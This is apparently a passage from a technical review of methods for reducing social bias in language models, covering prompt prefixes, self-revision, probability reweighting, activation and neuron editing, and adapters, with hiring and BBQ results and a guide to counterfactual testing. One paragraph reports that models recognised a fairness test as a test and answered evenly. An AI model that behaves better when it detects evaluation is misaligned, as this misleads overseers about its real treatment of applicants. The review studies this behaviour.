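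The hiring results for GPT-3.5 point the same way. When the researchers indicated gender with pronouns, the differences in hiring were not significant without the diversity sentence (p = 0.26) but highly significant with it. However, a p-value doesn't measure the size of a gap. This also weakens the paper's main comparison, because the paper's bias score is calculated from p-values. With many thousands of answers, even a tiny gap can bring the score close to its maximum.

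Asking for reasons also lowered the likelihood of hiring, by 15% with gendered names and 26% with pronouns. When the prompt already contained the diversity sentence, the drops were 40% and 34%, respectively. An employer who asks for reasons so that decisions are easier to check could end up rejecting many more applicants.

### Why the studies disagree

The direction of bias differs between models. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, without any debiasing text, on pairs of applications that differed only in having a distinctively Black or White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. None of its successors significantly favoured White names, and most favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. A prefix written to help Black applicants on GPT-3.5-turbo would therefore have been wrong for most of the later models. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant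 gap on either race or gender.

But the age of the model can't explain everything. Two of the studies asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for yes/no decisions on candidates with Black and White names. Gao and colleagues gave no instruction to be fair and found a gap of only 0.4 points in favour of Black names, while Karvonen and Marks gave such instructions and found a gap of 8 points. Both prompts named the company and the location, so the description of the company's culture is a likely cause of the difference, although the résumés and jobs also differed.

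The newest evidence is ambiguous in the same way. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage, using short prompts with no debiasing text. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In yes/no hiring decisions, the racial gap was 0.2 points. If these results hold in real use, a prefix has almost no bias to correct in these tasks. But older models also looked fair with similarly bare prompts, and Hoffstedde and colleagues found a clear preference for women in Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a more detailed prompt.

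The answer format also matters, and its effect is hard to predict. Written reasoning reduced the gap on Gemini 2.5 Flash in one setting, but in the Singapore study by Tan and colleagues, asking for a short explanation slightly increased the average disparity between groups. The effect differed between models, and none of the overall changes was statistically reliable. Results from testing a prefix with yes/no answers may not hold when the service also asks for reasons.

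Models can also recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model one application under four names from different racial groups, it ranked them equally every time. It did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. When asked afterwards what the request was for, models described the racial version as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Equal rankings in such a test are weak evidence of how the model treats applicants whose qualifications differ.

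### A test for the prompt in use

Because a prefix's effect depends so much on context, an employer has to test it with the model, job description, company text, selection rule and answer format used in the real service. A service that handles several employers needs to test the prefix with several of their prompts, because a prefix that works for one employer may fail for another.

The test uses counterfactual pairs, made by changing the names on real applications. If the service removes names, the pairs can differ in colleges, languages or activities instead. Testers should give the model one version at a time, or place that version among applications of varying quality if the service ranks candidates. They then run every pair through the prompt with the prefix, without it, and with a neutral text of similar length in its place.

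Both groups must have the same applications. Vohra and Ravikiran found an apparent racial gap of 0.32 rating points when they reworded their prompts, but the Black names in that part of the experiment had weaker applications. After they corrected for this, the gap was 0.01. They also recommend planting a known disparity in the data to check that the test can detect it. In their triage rankings, they reliably detected planted disparities of a quarter of a rank position or more, but not the smallest ones.

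For yes/no decisions, only the pairs with two different answers affect the gap. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the candidate from group A, and c the number in which it accepts only the candidate from group B. Then

gap = (b − c) / all pairs

and McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used, checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

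For GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 for White names and c was 443 for Black names, out of 24,024 pairs. The gap is 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, and χ² is about 186, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. If several pairs come from the same application or job, they are not independent, and the analysis has to allow for that.

This formula tests whether a gap exists, not whether a prefix changed it. A gap can be significant without the prefix and non-significant with it even if its size barely changed, so that result doesn't prove the prefix helped. The employer has to estimate the difference between the two gaps and its margin of error. If the model gives different answers in about a tenth of pairs, a test with 1,000 pairs would detect a fall in the gap from 8 points to 4 about 80% of the time. A test with 230 pairs would usually miss it.

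The test report should give each group's acceptance rate, the gap between groups, and the number of refusals, with and without the prefix. A smaller gap counts as an improvement only if the acceptance rate stays near the level the employer wants. Even then, the model could be choosing at random, so the test also needs clearly strong and clearly weak applications to check that the model still distinguishes between them.

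## Methods that fit the correction to each prompt

With a fixed prefix, the model must work out what correction, if any, each prompt needs. Other methods handle part of this task. Some choose between prefixes or make the model check its first answer, and these only require sending and receiving text. Others compare the model's probabilities or change its internal states, which requires more access to the model.

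### Choosing the prefix by question

Fixed instructions often make models answer "unknown" even when the text contains the answer. Bae and colleagues designed their method, DeCAP, to avoid this trade-off. It handles each multiple-choice question as follows:

1. A helper model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers the question and gives a reason.
2. A program compares the helper's answer, combined with the question, with the original text. It uses ROUGE, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words and phrases two passages share.
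3. If the score is below 0.35, DeCAP treats the question as ambiguous and adds Si and colleagues' rule about choosing "unknown". Otherwise it adds a sentence telling the model to choose the right answer when it has sufficient information.
4. The helper writes a neutral sentence about the situation, which DeCAP inserts after the text. As examples, the helper gets the five most similar entries from a collection of sensitive questions with acceptable responses.
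5. The target model answers the question.

The second step relies on how models explain their answers. The helper can mostly repeat the text to justify its choice when the text contains the answer, but has to bring in other words when it doesn't. On BBQ, the average overlap between explanation and text was 0.448 for disambiguated questions and 0.251 for ambiguous ones.

The detector classified 88.1% of ambiguous and 87.9% of disambiguated questions correctly. The same helper did much worse when asked directly whether the text contained enough information. GPT-4 was slightly more accurate overall than the detector when asked directly, so a strong model may not need the word comparison.

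These are the BBQ results averaged over eight models. The bias score is the average size of the scores for the two kinds of question.

| Method | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing text | 46.93% | 9.65 |
| Best fixed instruction | 57.99% | 3.92 |
| Neutral guidance only | 50.43% | 6.91 |
| Choice of sentence only | 69.05% | 4.29 |
| Full DeCAP | 69.80% | 2.13 |

Choosing between two sentences gives nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The guidance adds less than a point of accuracy but halves the bias score. Without the guidance, the bias score is slightly worse than with the best fixed instruction.

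DeCAP's advantage over the fixed instruction comes mostly from disambiguated questions. DeCAP lowered accuracy on these by about 5 points, while the instruction lowered it by about 26. On ambiguous questions the two were close, at 69.09% and 71.87%.

Mistakes by the detector greatly reduce accuracy. Llama-3-8B answered 71.2% of disambiguated questions correctly when the detector had classified them correctly, and 11.0% when the detector had misclassified them. Its accuracy without any debiasing text was about 66%. The misclassified questions may also be harder, but a model told to choose "unknown" will often do so even when the context gives the answer.

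The guidance can itself repeat a stereotype. For a question about a man with a mental illness who became violent, the guidance included the claim that "people with mental illnesses can be overwhelmed by traumatic events". Bae and colleagues had ChatGPT judge the guidance, and ChatGPT rated 78.6% of the sentences as neutral when the final answer was right, compared with 65.3% when the answer was wrong.

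All eight models used the same helper, so the weaker ones were guided by a stronger one. GPT-4o, which needed less help, had nearly the same accuracy without DeCAP (87.05%) as with it (87.08%), while its bias score fell from 3.74 to 1.17. The main benefit for a strong model is therefore avoiding the 20-point loss of accuracy that the fixed instruction caused.

The cut-off of 0.35 may also need care. Bae and colleagues say that the exact value makes little difference, but Llama-3-8B's accuracy ranged from 69.8% to 87.2% for cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.4. The highest figure may be a misprint, because it is far above those for nearby cut-offs.

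DeCAP took 0.21 seconds per question, compared with 0.04 for the fixed instruction. It also covers only one distinction, whether the text contains the answer, so it can't help a model decide when the law treats two groups differently. Bae and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice questions.

### Asking the model to revise its answer

A method can also have the model revise its own first answer, without classifying the prompt. Furniturewala and colleagues tested two versions. In self-refinement, the model answers the prompt, then receives its answer back with a request to write something unbiased. Implication prompting adds a step in between, in which the model states what its first answer implies about a group.

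In one of the paper's examples, the model completed "The woman had a job as" with "an executive secretary". It then wrote that this text implied women are secretaries. With both the first completion and that implication in the prompt, the model's final completion was "an executive".

The table shows averages over the four models that Furniturewala and colleagues used for their prefix tests, calculated from the paper's figures. The last column gives the regard differences without their signs.

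| Method | Stereotype score (ideal 50) | ICAT (ideal 100) | Regard difference (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 64.98 | 64.84 | 0.13 |
| Role prefix | 65.15 | 65.38 | 0.10 |
| Self-refinement, instruction | 60.64 | 72.06 | 0.11 |
| Self-refinement, role | 62.06 | 70.40 | 0.09 |
| Implication prompting | 60.05 | 73.87 | 0.09 |

On StereoSet, both methods clearly did better than a prefix alone. A second round of self-refinement added almost nothing. The regard differences are too close to the sampling error to rank the methods. On Llama-2, every multi-step version made regard worse, raising the average difference from 0.08 to between 0.13 and 0.27.

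Furniturewala and colleagues also tested whether the implication has to fit the answer. They replaced it with a fixed statement that the text contained stereotypes about gender, race, religion or other attributes. The average ICAT score was 72.71, about a point below the score with generated implications, and on GPT-J the fixed statement did better. But the average regard difference rose to 0.29, more than twice the level with no debiasing.

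Most of the StereoSet gain therefore seems to come from showing the model its first answer and asking for another, regardless of the explanation's content. Implications written by the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama also worked about as well as those from a 13-billion-parameter model. A fitting explanation appears to matter more for free text, but the final prompts in the two conditions also differed in other ways.

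Gallegos, Aponte and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*, applied similar ideas to BBQ. In their explanation method, the model first explains which answers rely on invalid assumptions and then answers the question. In their reprompting method, it answers, receives an instruction to remove bias, and answers again. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 15,556 ambiguous questions:

| Method | Bias score | Accuracy |
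|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.136 | 69.8% |
| Explanation | 0.045 | 83.8% |
| Reprompting | 0.023 | 82.1% |

Reprompting corrected a wrong answer in 19.5% of cases and made a right one wrong in 4.5%. It also produced more refusals and invalid answers, which Gallegos and colleagues left out of the scores. On gender questions, these rose from 0.3% to 5.1%.

All of these questions were ambiguous, so any push towards answering "unknown" would raise accuracy. Bae and colleagues tested the explanation method on both ambiguous and disambiguated questions and found such a push. Averaged over their eight models, accuracy rose from 21.26% to 52.99% on ambiguous questions but fell from 72.60% to 50.39% on disambiguated ones. For the larger FLAN-T5 model, accuracy on disambiguated questions fell from 96.26% to 35.35%.

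The wording may partly explain this, because asking which answers rely on invalid assumptions suggests that some of them do, even when the text gives the answer. The model's explanation is specific to each question, but the request that prompts it stays the same, as a prefix does.

Bae and colleagues also warn that the explanation comes from the same biased model and can pass its bias on to the answer. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* reports a result consistent with this. On a version of WinoBias where the model fills in a missing pronoun, Llama-3.1 chose the stereotyped pronoun 62.63% of the time without debiasing and 85.61% with Gallegos and colleagues' approach. A fixed prefix lowered the share to 58.08%. The result doesn't show whether biased explanations caused the increase, and on the smaller Llama-3.2 the same approach reduced the share from 95.71% to 88.64%. Sivakumar and colleagues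 also found little benefit when they tested a revision step on WinoBias.

### Reversing the effect of a biased prefix

Some methods add a prefix that invites bias and then steer the model away from whatever that prefix makes more likely. Self-debiasing (Schick et al., 2021), an early example, uses a description of unwanted text as the prefix.

Furniturewala and colleagues tested Schick and colleagues' method on GPT-J, where their own two prefixes had slightly lowered the ICAT score. The method raised the score from 64.08 to between 69.57 and 71.47, depending on which kind of bias the description named. Since the method failed Morabito and colleagues' reversal test, it is unclear how much of this gain depends on the description.

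Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, turned the idea into a method with adjustable strength. Let C be the prompt, I the prefix and w a possible next token. The prefix changes the log-probability of w by

d = log P(w | I, C) − log P(w | C)

PREADD multiplies this change by a number α before applying it:

new log-probability = log P(w | C) + α × d

PREADD then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With α = 1, this is the same as using an ordinary prefix. With α = −1, PREADD applies the opposite of the prefix's effect, and the probability of w becomes proportional to P(w | C)² / P(w | I, C).

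In this invented example, the only possible next words are "she" and "he". The prefix says that the text exhibits gender stereotypes, and α is −1.

| Prompt | "She", no prefix | "She", stereotype prefix | "She", PREADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The nurse said that" | 80% | 90% | 64% |
| "The teacher said that" | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| "The engineer said that" | 20% | 10% | 36% |

For the nurse, "she" gets 0.80² / 0.90 = 0.71 and "he" gets 0.20² / 0.10 = 0.40, so the new probability of "she" is 0.71 / 1.11, or 64%. The same prefix lowers the probability of "she" for the nurse and raises it for the engineer. This works only if the biased prefix strengthens each prompt's own stereotype. If the prefix makes "he" more likely in every sentence, PREADD will make "she" more likely in every sentence.

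Pei and colleagues tested gender bias on WinoBias sentences cut off just before the pronoun. They measured how far the probability of a female pronoun was from 50%, averaged over 40 occupations. As a comparison, they used the plain prefix "The following text does not exhibit gender stereotypes."

| Model | No prefix | Plain prefix | PREADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.201 | 0.254 | 0.157 |
| GPT-J | 0.252 | 0.219 | 0.146 |

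The plain prefix made OPT-6.7B more biased than it was with no prefix, but reduced bias in GPT-J. PREADD produced the lowest bias in both models.

The detailed results for OPT-6.7B explain the plain prefix's failure and cast doubt on how well PREADD adapted. These are the probabilities of a female pronoun for five of the occupations:

| Occupation | No prefix | Plain prefix | PREADD |
|---|---|---|---|
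| Carpenter | 10.5% | 5.9% | 22.4% |
| Mechanic | 27.6% | 11.0% | 51.4% |
| Salesperson | 47.6% | 23.2% | 68.1% |
| Hairdresser | 69.9% | 63.9% | 75.0% |
| Nurse | 80.5% | 77.2% | 80.8% |

The plain prefix made female pronouns less likely for 35 of the 40 occupations. The model already favoured male pronouns for 30 of them, so the prefix increased the average bias.

PREADD did nearly the reverse, making female pronouns more likely for 33 occupations. Eight of the ten occupations that already leaned towards women became more skewed. Its success on this model therefore came largely because a shift towards female pronouns happened to reduce the bias for most occupations, and the average doesn't show that it increased the bias for others.

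PREADD needs the model's probabilities at every step and must compute them twice for each token. Pei and colleagues found that text quality broke down when the strength setting, α, went past about 2.5 in either direction, and that making α more negative than −1.5 did not reduce gender bias further.

### Editing internal states

Activation editing works on the lists of numbers that a model computes in each layer as it reads a prompt. Karvonen and Marks turned to it after debiasing instructions failed in their hiring tests. They prepared the edit once for each model:

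1. They ran the model on made-up scenarios that differed in the person's race or gender, and averaged the internal states for each group at every layer.
2. The difference between two groups' averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction u that represents race or gender inside the model.
3. They found where each group's average lies along u and took the midpoint, b.

When the model then reads a résumé, the edit changes each internal state v to

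v′ = v − (position of v along u − b) × u

If the midpoint is 4, a state at position 6 moves down by 2 and a state at position 3 moves up by 1. Both end at 4, and the rest of each state stays the same. The size and direction of the correction therefore depend on the input, whereas the simplest kind of activation editing adds the same amount to every input. The edit applies to race and gender at once, at every token and in every layer.

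Karvonen and Marks tested it on four open-weight models, and the remaining gaps between groups were typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. The edit also reduced the preference for alumni of historically Black colleges, even though the made-up scenarios signalled race through names or direct statements. This is encouraging because Nguyen and Tan, who edited race representations in two small models, achieved only moderate reductions that carried over poorly to other prompts.

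The debiasing instructions stayed in the prompt throughout, so these results show what editing adds to a prefix but not how well editing would work alone.

The edit had some side effects. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly, and acceptance rates changed in the realistic hiring test:

| Model | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | Accepted, before | Accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
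| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The edit seems to have made Gemma-3 12B more lenient towards everyone. Its acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. Correcting bias, which Karvonen and Marks say is the main reason acceptance rates changed, can't explain a rise that large. Raising one group to the level of the other lifts the average by only half the gap between them, and the largest average gaps in the study were about 12 points.

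A cruder edit, which set the position along u to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint edit hides race and gender in every prompt, so it might also remove them where they should affect the answer, as in questions about anti-discrimination law, and MMLU would not reveal this problem.

### Resetting individual neurons

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, from February 2026, changes individual neurons at the last step before the model produces its probabilities. The method first looks for words that make the model most certain about a person's group. For gender in Llama-3.1, these included "gentle", "nurturing" and "cheerleader".

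It then scores each neuron by gradually raising its activity from zero to its normal level and adding up the effect on bias. The forward version measures how confidently the model predicts the group from such a word. The backward version measures how much the model's choice of such words varies between groups. Finally, the method holds the highest-scoring neurons at a constant value.

The constant is the same for every prompt, but the size of the change depends on how active the neuron would have been. If it was already close to the constant, almost nothing changes. These are the accuracies on BBQ, averaged over gender, nationality and religion:

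| Method | Llama-3.1, ambiguous | Llama-3.1, disambiguated | Llama-3.2, ambiguous | Llama-3.2, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54.50% | 91.18% | 58.95% | 84.61% |
| Fixed prefix | 75.13% | 86.08% | 82.81% | 69.03% |
| Gallegos and colleagues' approach | 87.73% | 73.02% | 66.06% | 74.17% |
| Neurons, forward | 66.45% | 88.87% | 68.78% | 81.59% |
| Neurons, backward | 74.46% | 88.95% | 68.08% | 79.95% |

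Resetting neurons lowered scores on disambiguated questions by 2 to 5 points, less than either prompting method did. On Llama-3.1, the backward version also nearly matched the prefix on ambiguous questions. On Llama-3.2, the prefix improved so much more on ambiguous questions that it had the highest average across both kinds, 75.92%.

The neuron method had a larger advantage on the pronoun test. On Llama-3.2, the backward version cut the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped choices from 91.42 points to 3.04, while the prefix raised it slightly, to 92.42. On StereoSet's gender items, the forward version lowered Llama-3.1's stereotype score from 77.34 to 68.75, while the prefix raised it to 81.89.

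### Intervening only on some inputs

The methods described so far change how the model handles every prompt. In *Acmite*, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (October 2026) intervene only when a prompt resembles a known stereotype. Their method covers only gender.

A language model first turned examples from two existing datasets into 3,953 short descriptions of gender stereotypes. Each has a fair counterpart. For example, the claim that women lack technical competence is paired with a statement that defines technical competence by individual skills.

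They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a program can switch on or off, while keeping the original weights frozen. The training had three aims:

- The model should still give a good answer to an ordinary, neutral task.
- Adding a stereotype to the prompt should barely change the model's predictions.
- Its predictions after reading a stereotype should match those after reading the fair counterpart.

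The third aim is there because a model could ignore an added stereotype and still have the same bias in its normal answers.

A separate small model converts each new prompt and the stored stereotypes into lists of numbers and measures how similar the prompt is to each stereotype. If the closest stereotype scores at least 0.60, the adapter is on. Otherwise the original model answers, so unrelated prompts that score below 0.60 are handled as before.

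The gains were modest, as the gender results for two small models show:

| Measure | Phi-4-mini, before | Phi-4-mini, after | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ accuracy, ambiguous | 92.37% | 89.54% | 91.54% | 91.68% |
| BBQ accuracy, disambiguated | 89.42% | 90.09% | 86.57% | 86.78% |
| CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | 59.06 | 55.63 | 57.50 | 56.25 |
| StereoSet stereotype score (ideal 50) | 67.45 | 64.39 | 67.54 | 67.02 |

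Unlike a typical debiasing prefix, the adapter did not lower accuracy on disambiguated questions, but on Phi-4-mini it lowered accuracy on ambiguous ones by almost three points. Lan and colleagues compared Acmite with other methods that involve training or editing, but not with a prefix.

The similarity check could miss some of the most important cases, such as a résumé that suggests the applicant's gender only through a first name. That résumé may not resemble any stored stereotype, so the original model would evaluate it without correcting for bias. The adapter is the same for every prompt that triggers it, so it still has to determine the direction of the correction for each one.

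### Access, cost and side effects

Users of a closed model can use only the first four methods in this table, unless the provider gives access to the model's probabilities. The methods that change internal states or weights can be combined with a prefix, as Karvonen and Marks did.

| Method | Access needed | Extra computation | Adaptation to the prompt | Known side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
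| Fixed prefix | Text only | A few more tokens | Only what the model works out for itself | Often lower accuracy when the text contains the answer |
| DeCAP | Text, plus a helper model | About five times as long per question as a fixed instruction | Chooses one of two sentences and writes guidance | Low accuracy when the detector is wrong |
| Self-refinement and implication prompting | Text only | One or two more model calls | Uses the model's first answer | Worse regard on Llama-2 |
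| Explanation and reprompting | Text only | One more model call | Uses an explanation or the first answer | Large accuracy losses on disambiguated questions with explanation; more refusals with reprompting |
| PREADD | Output probabilities | Probabilities computed twice per token | Reverses a biased prefix's effect on that prompt | More skew for some occupations; poor text at high strength |
| Activation editing | Internal states | Preparation once per model, then a small calculation per token | Moves every input to the same neutral point | MMLU losses of 0.1 to 3.7 points; changed acceptance rates |
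| Neuron resetting | Internal states and gradients | A search for neurons once per model | Changes each neuron by a different amount, depending on its activity | Losses of 2 to 5 points on disambiguated questions |
| Acmite | Weights | Training once, then a similarity check per prompt | Acts only on prompts that resemble a stored stereotype | Slightly lower accuracy on ambiguous questions for one model |
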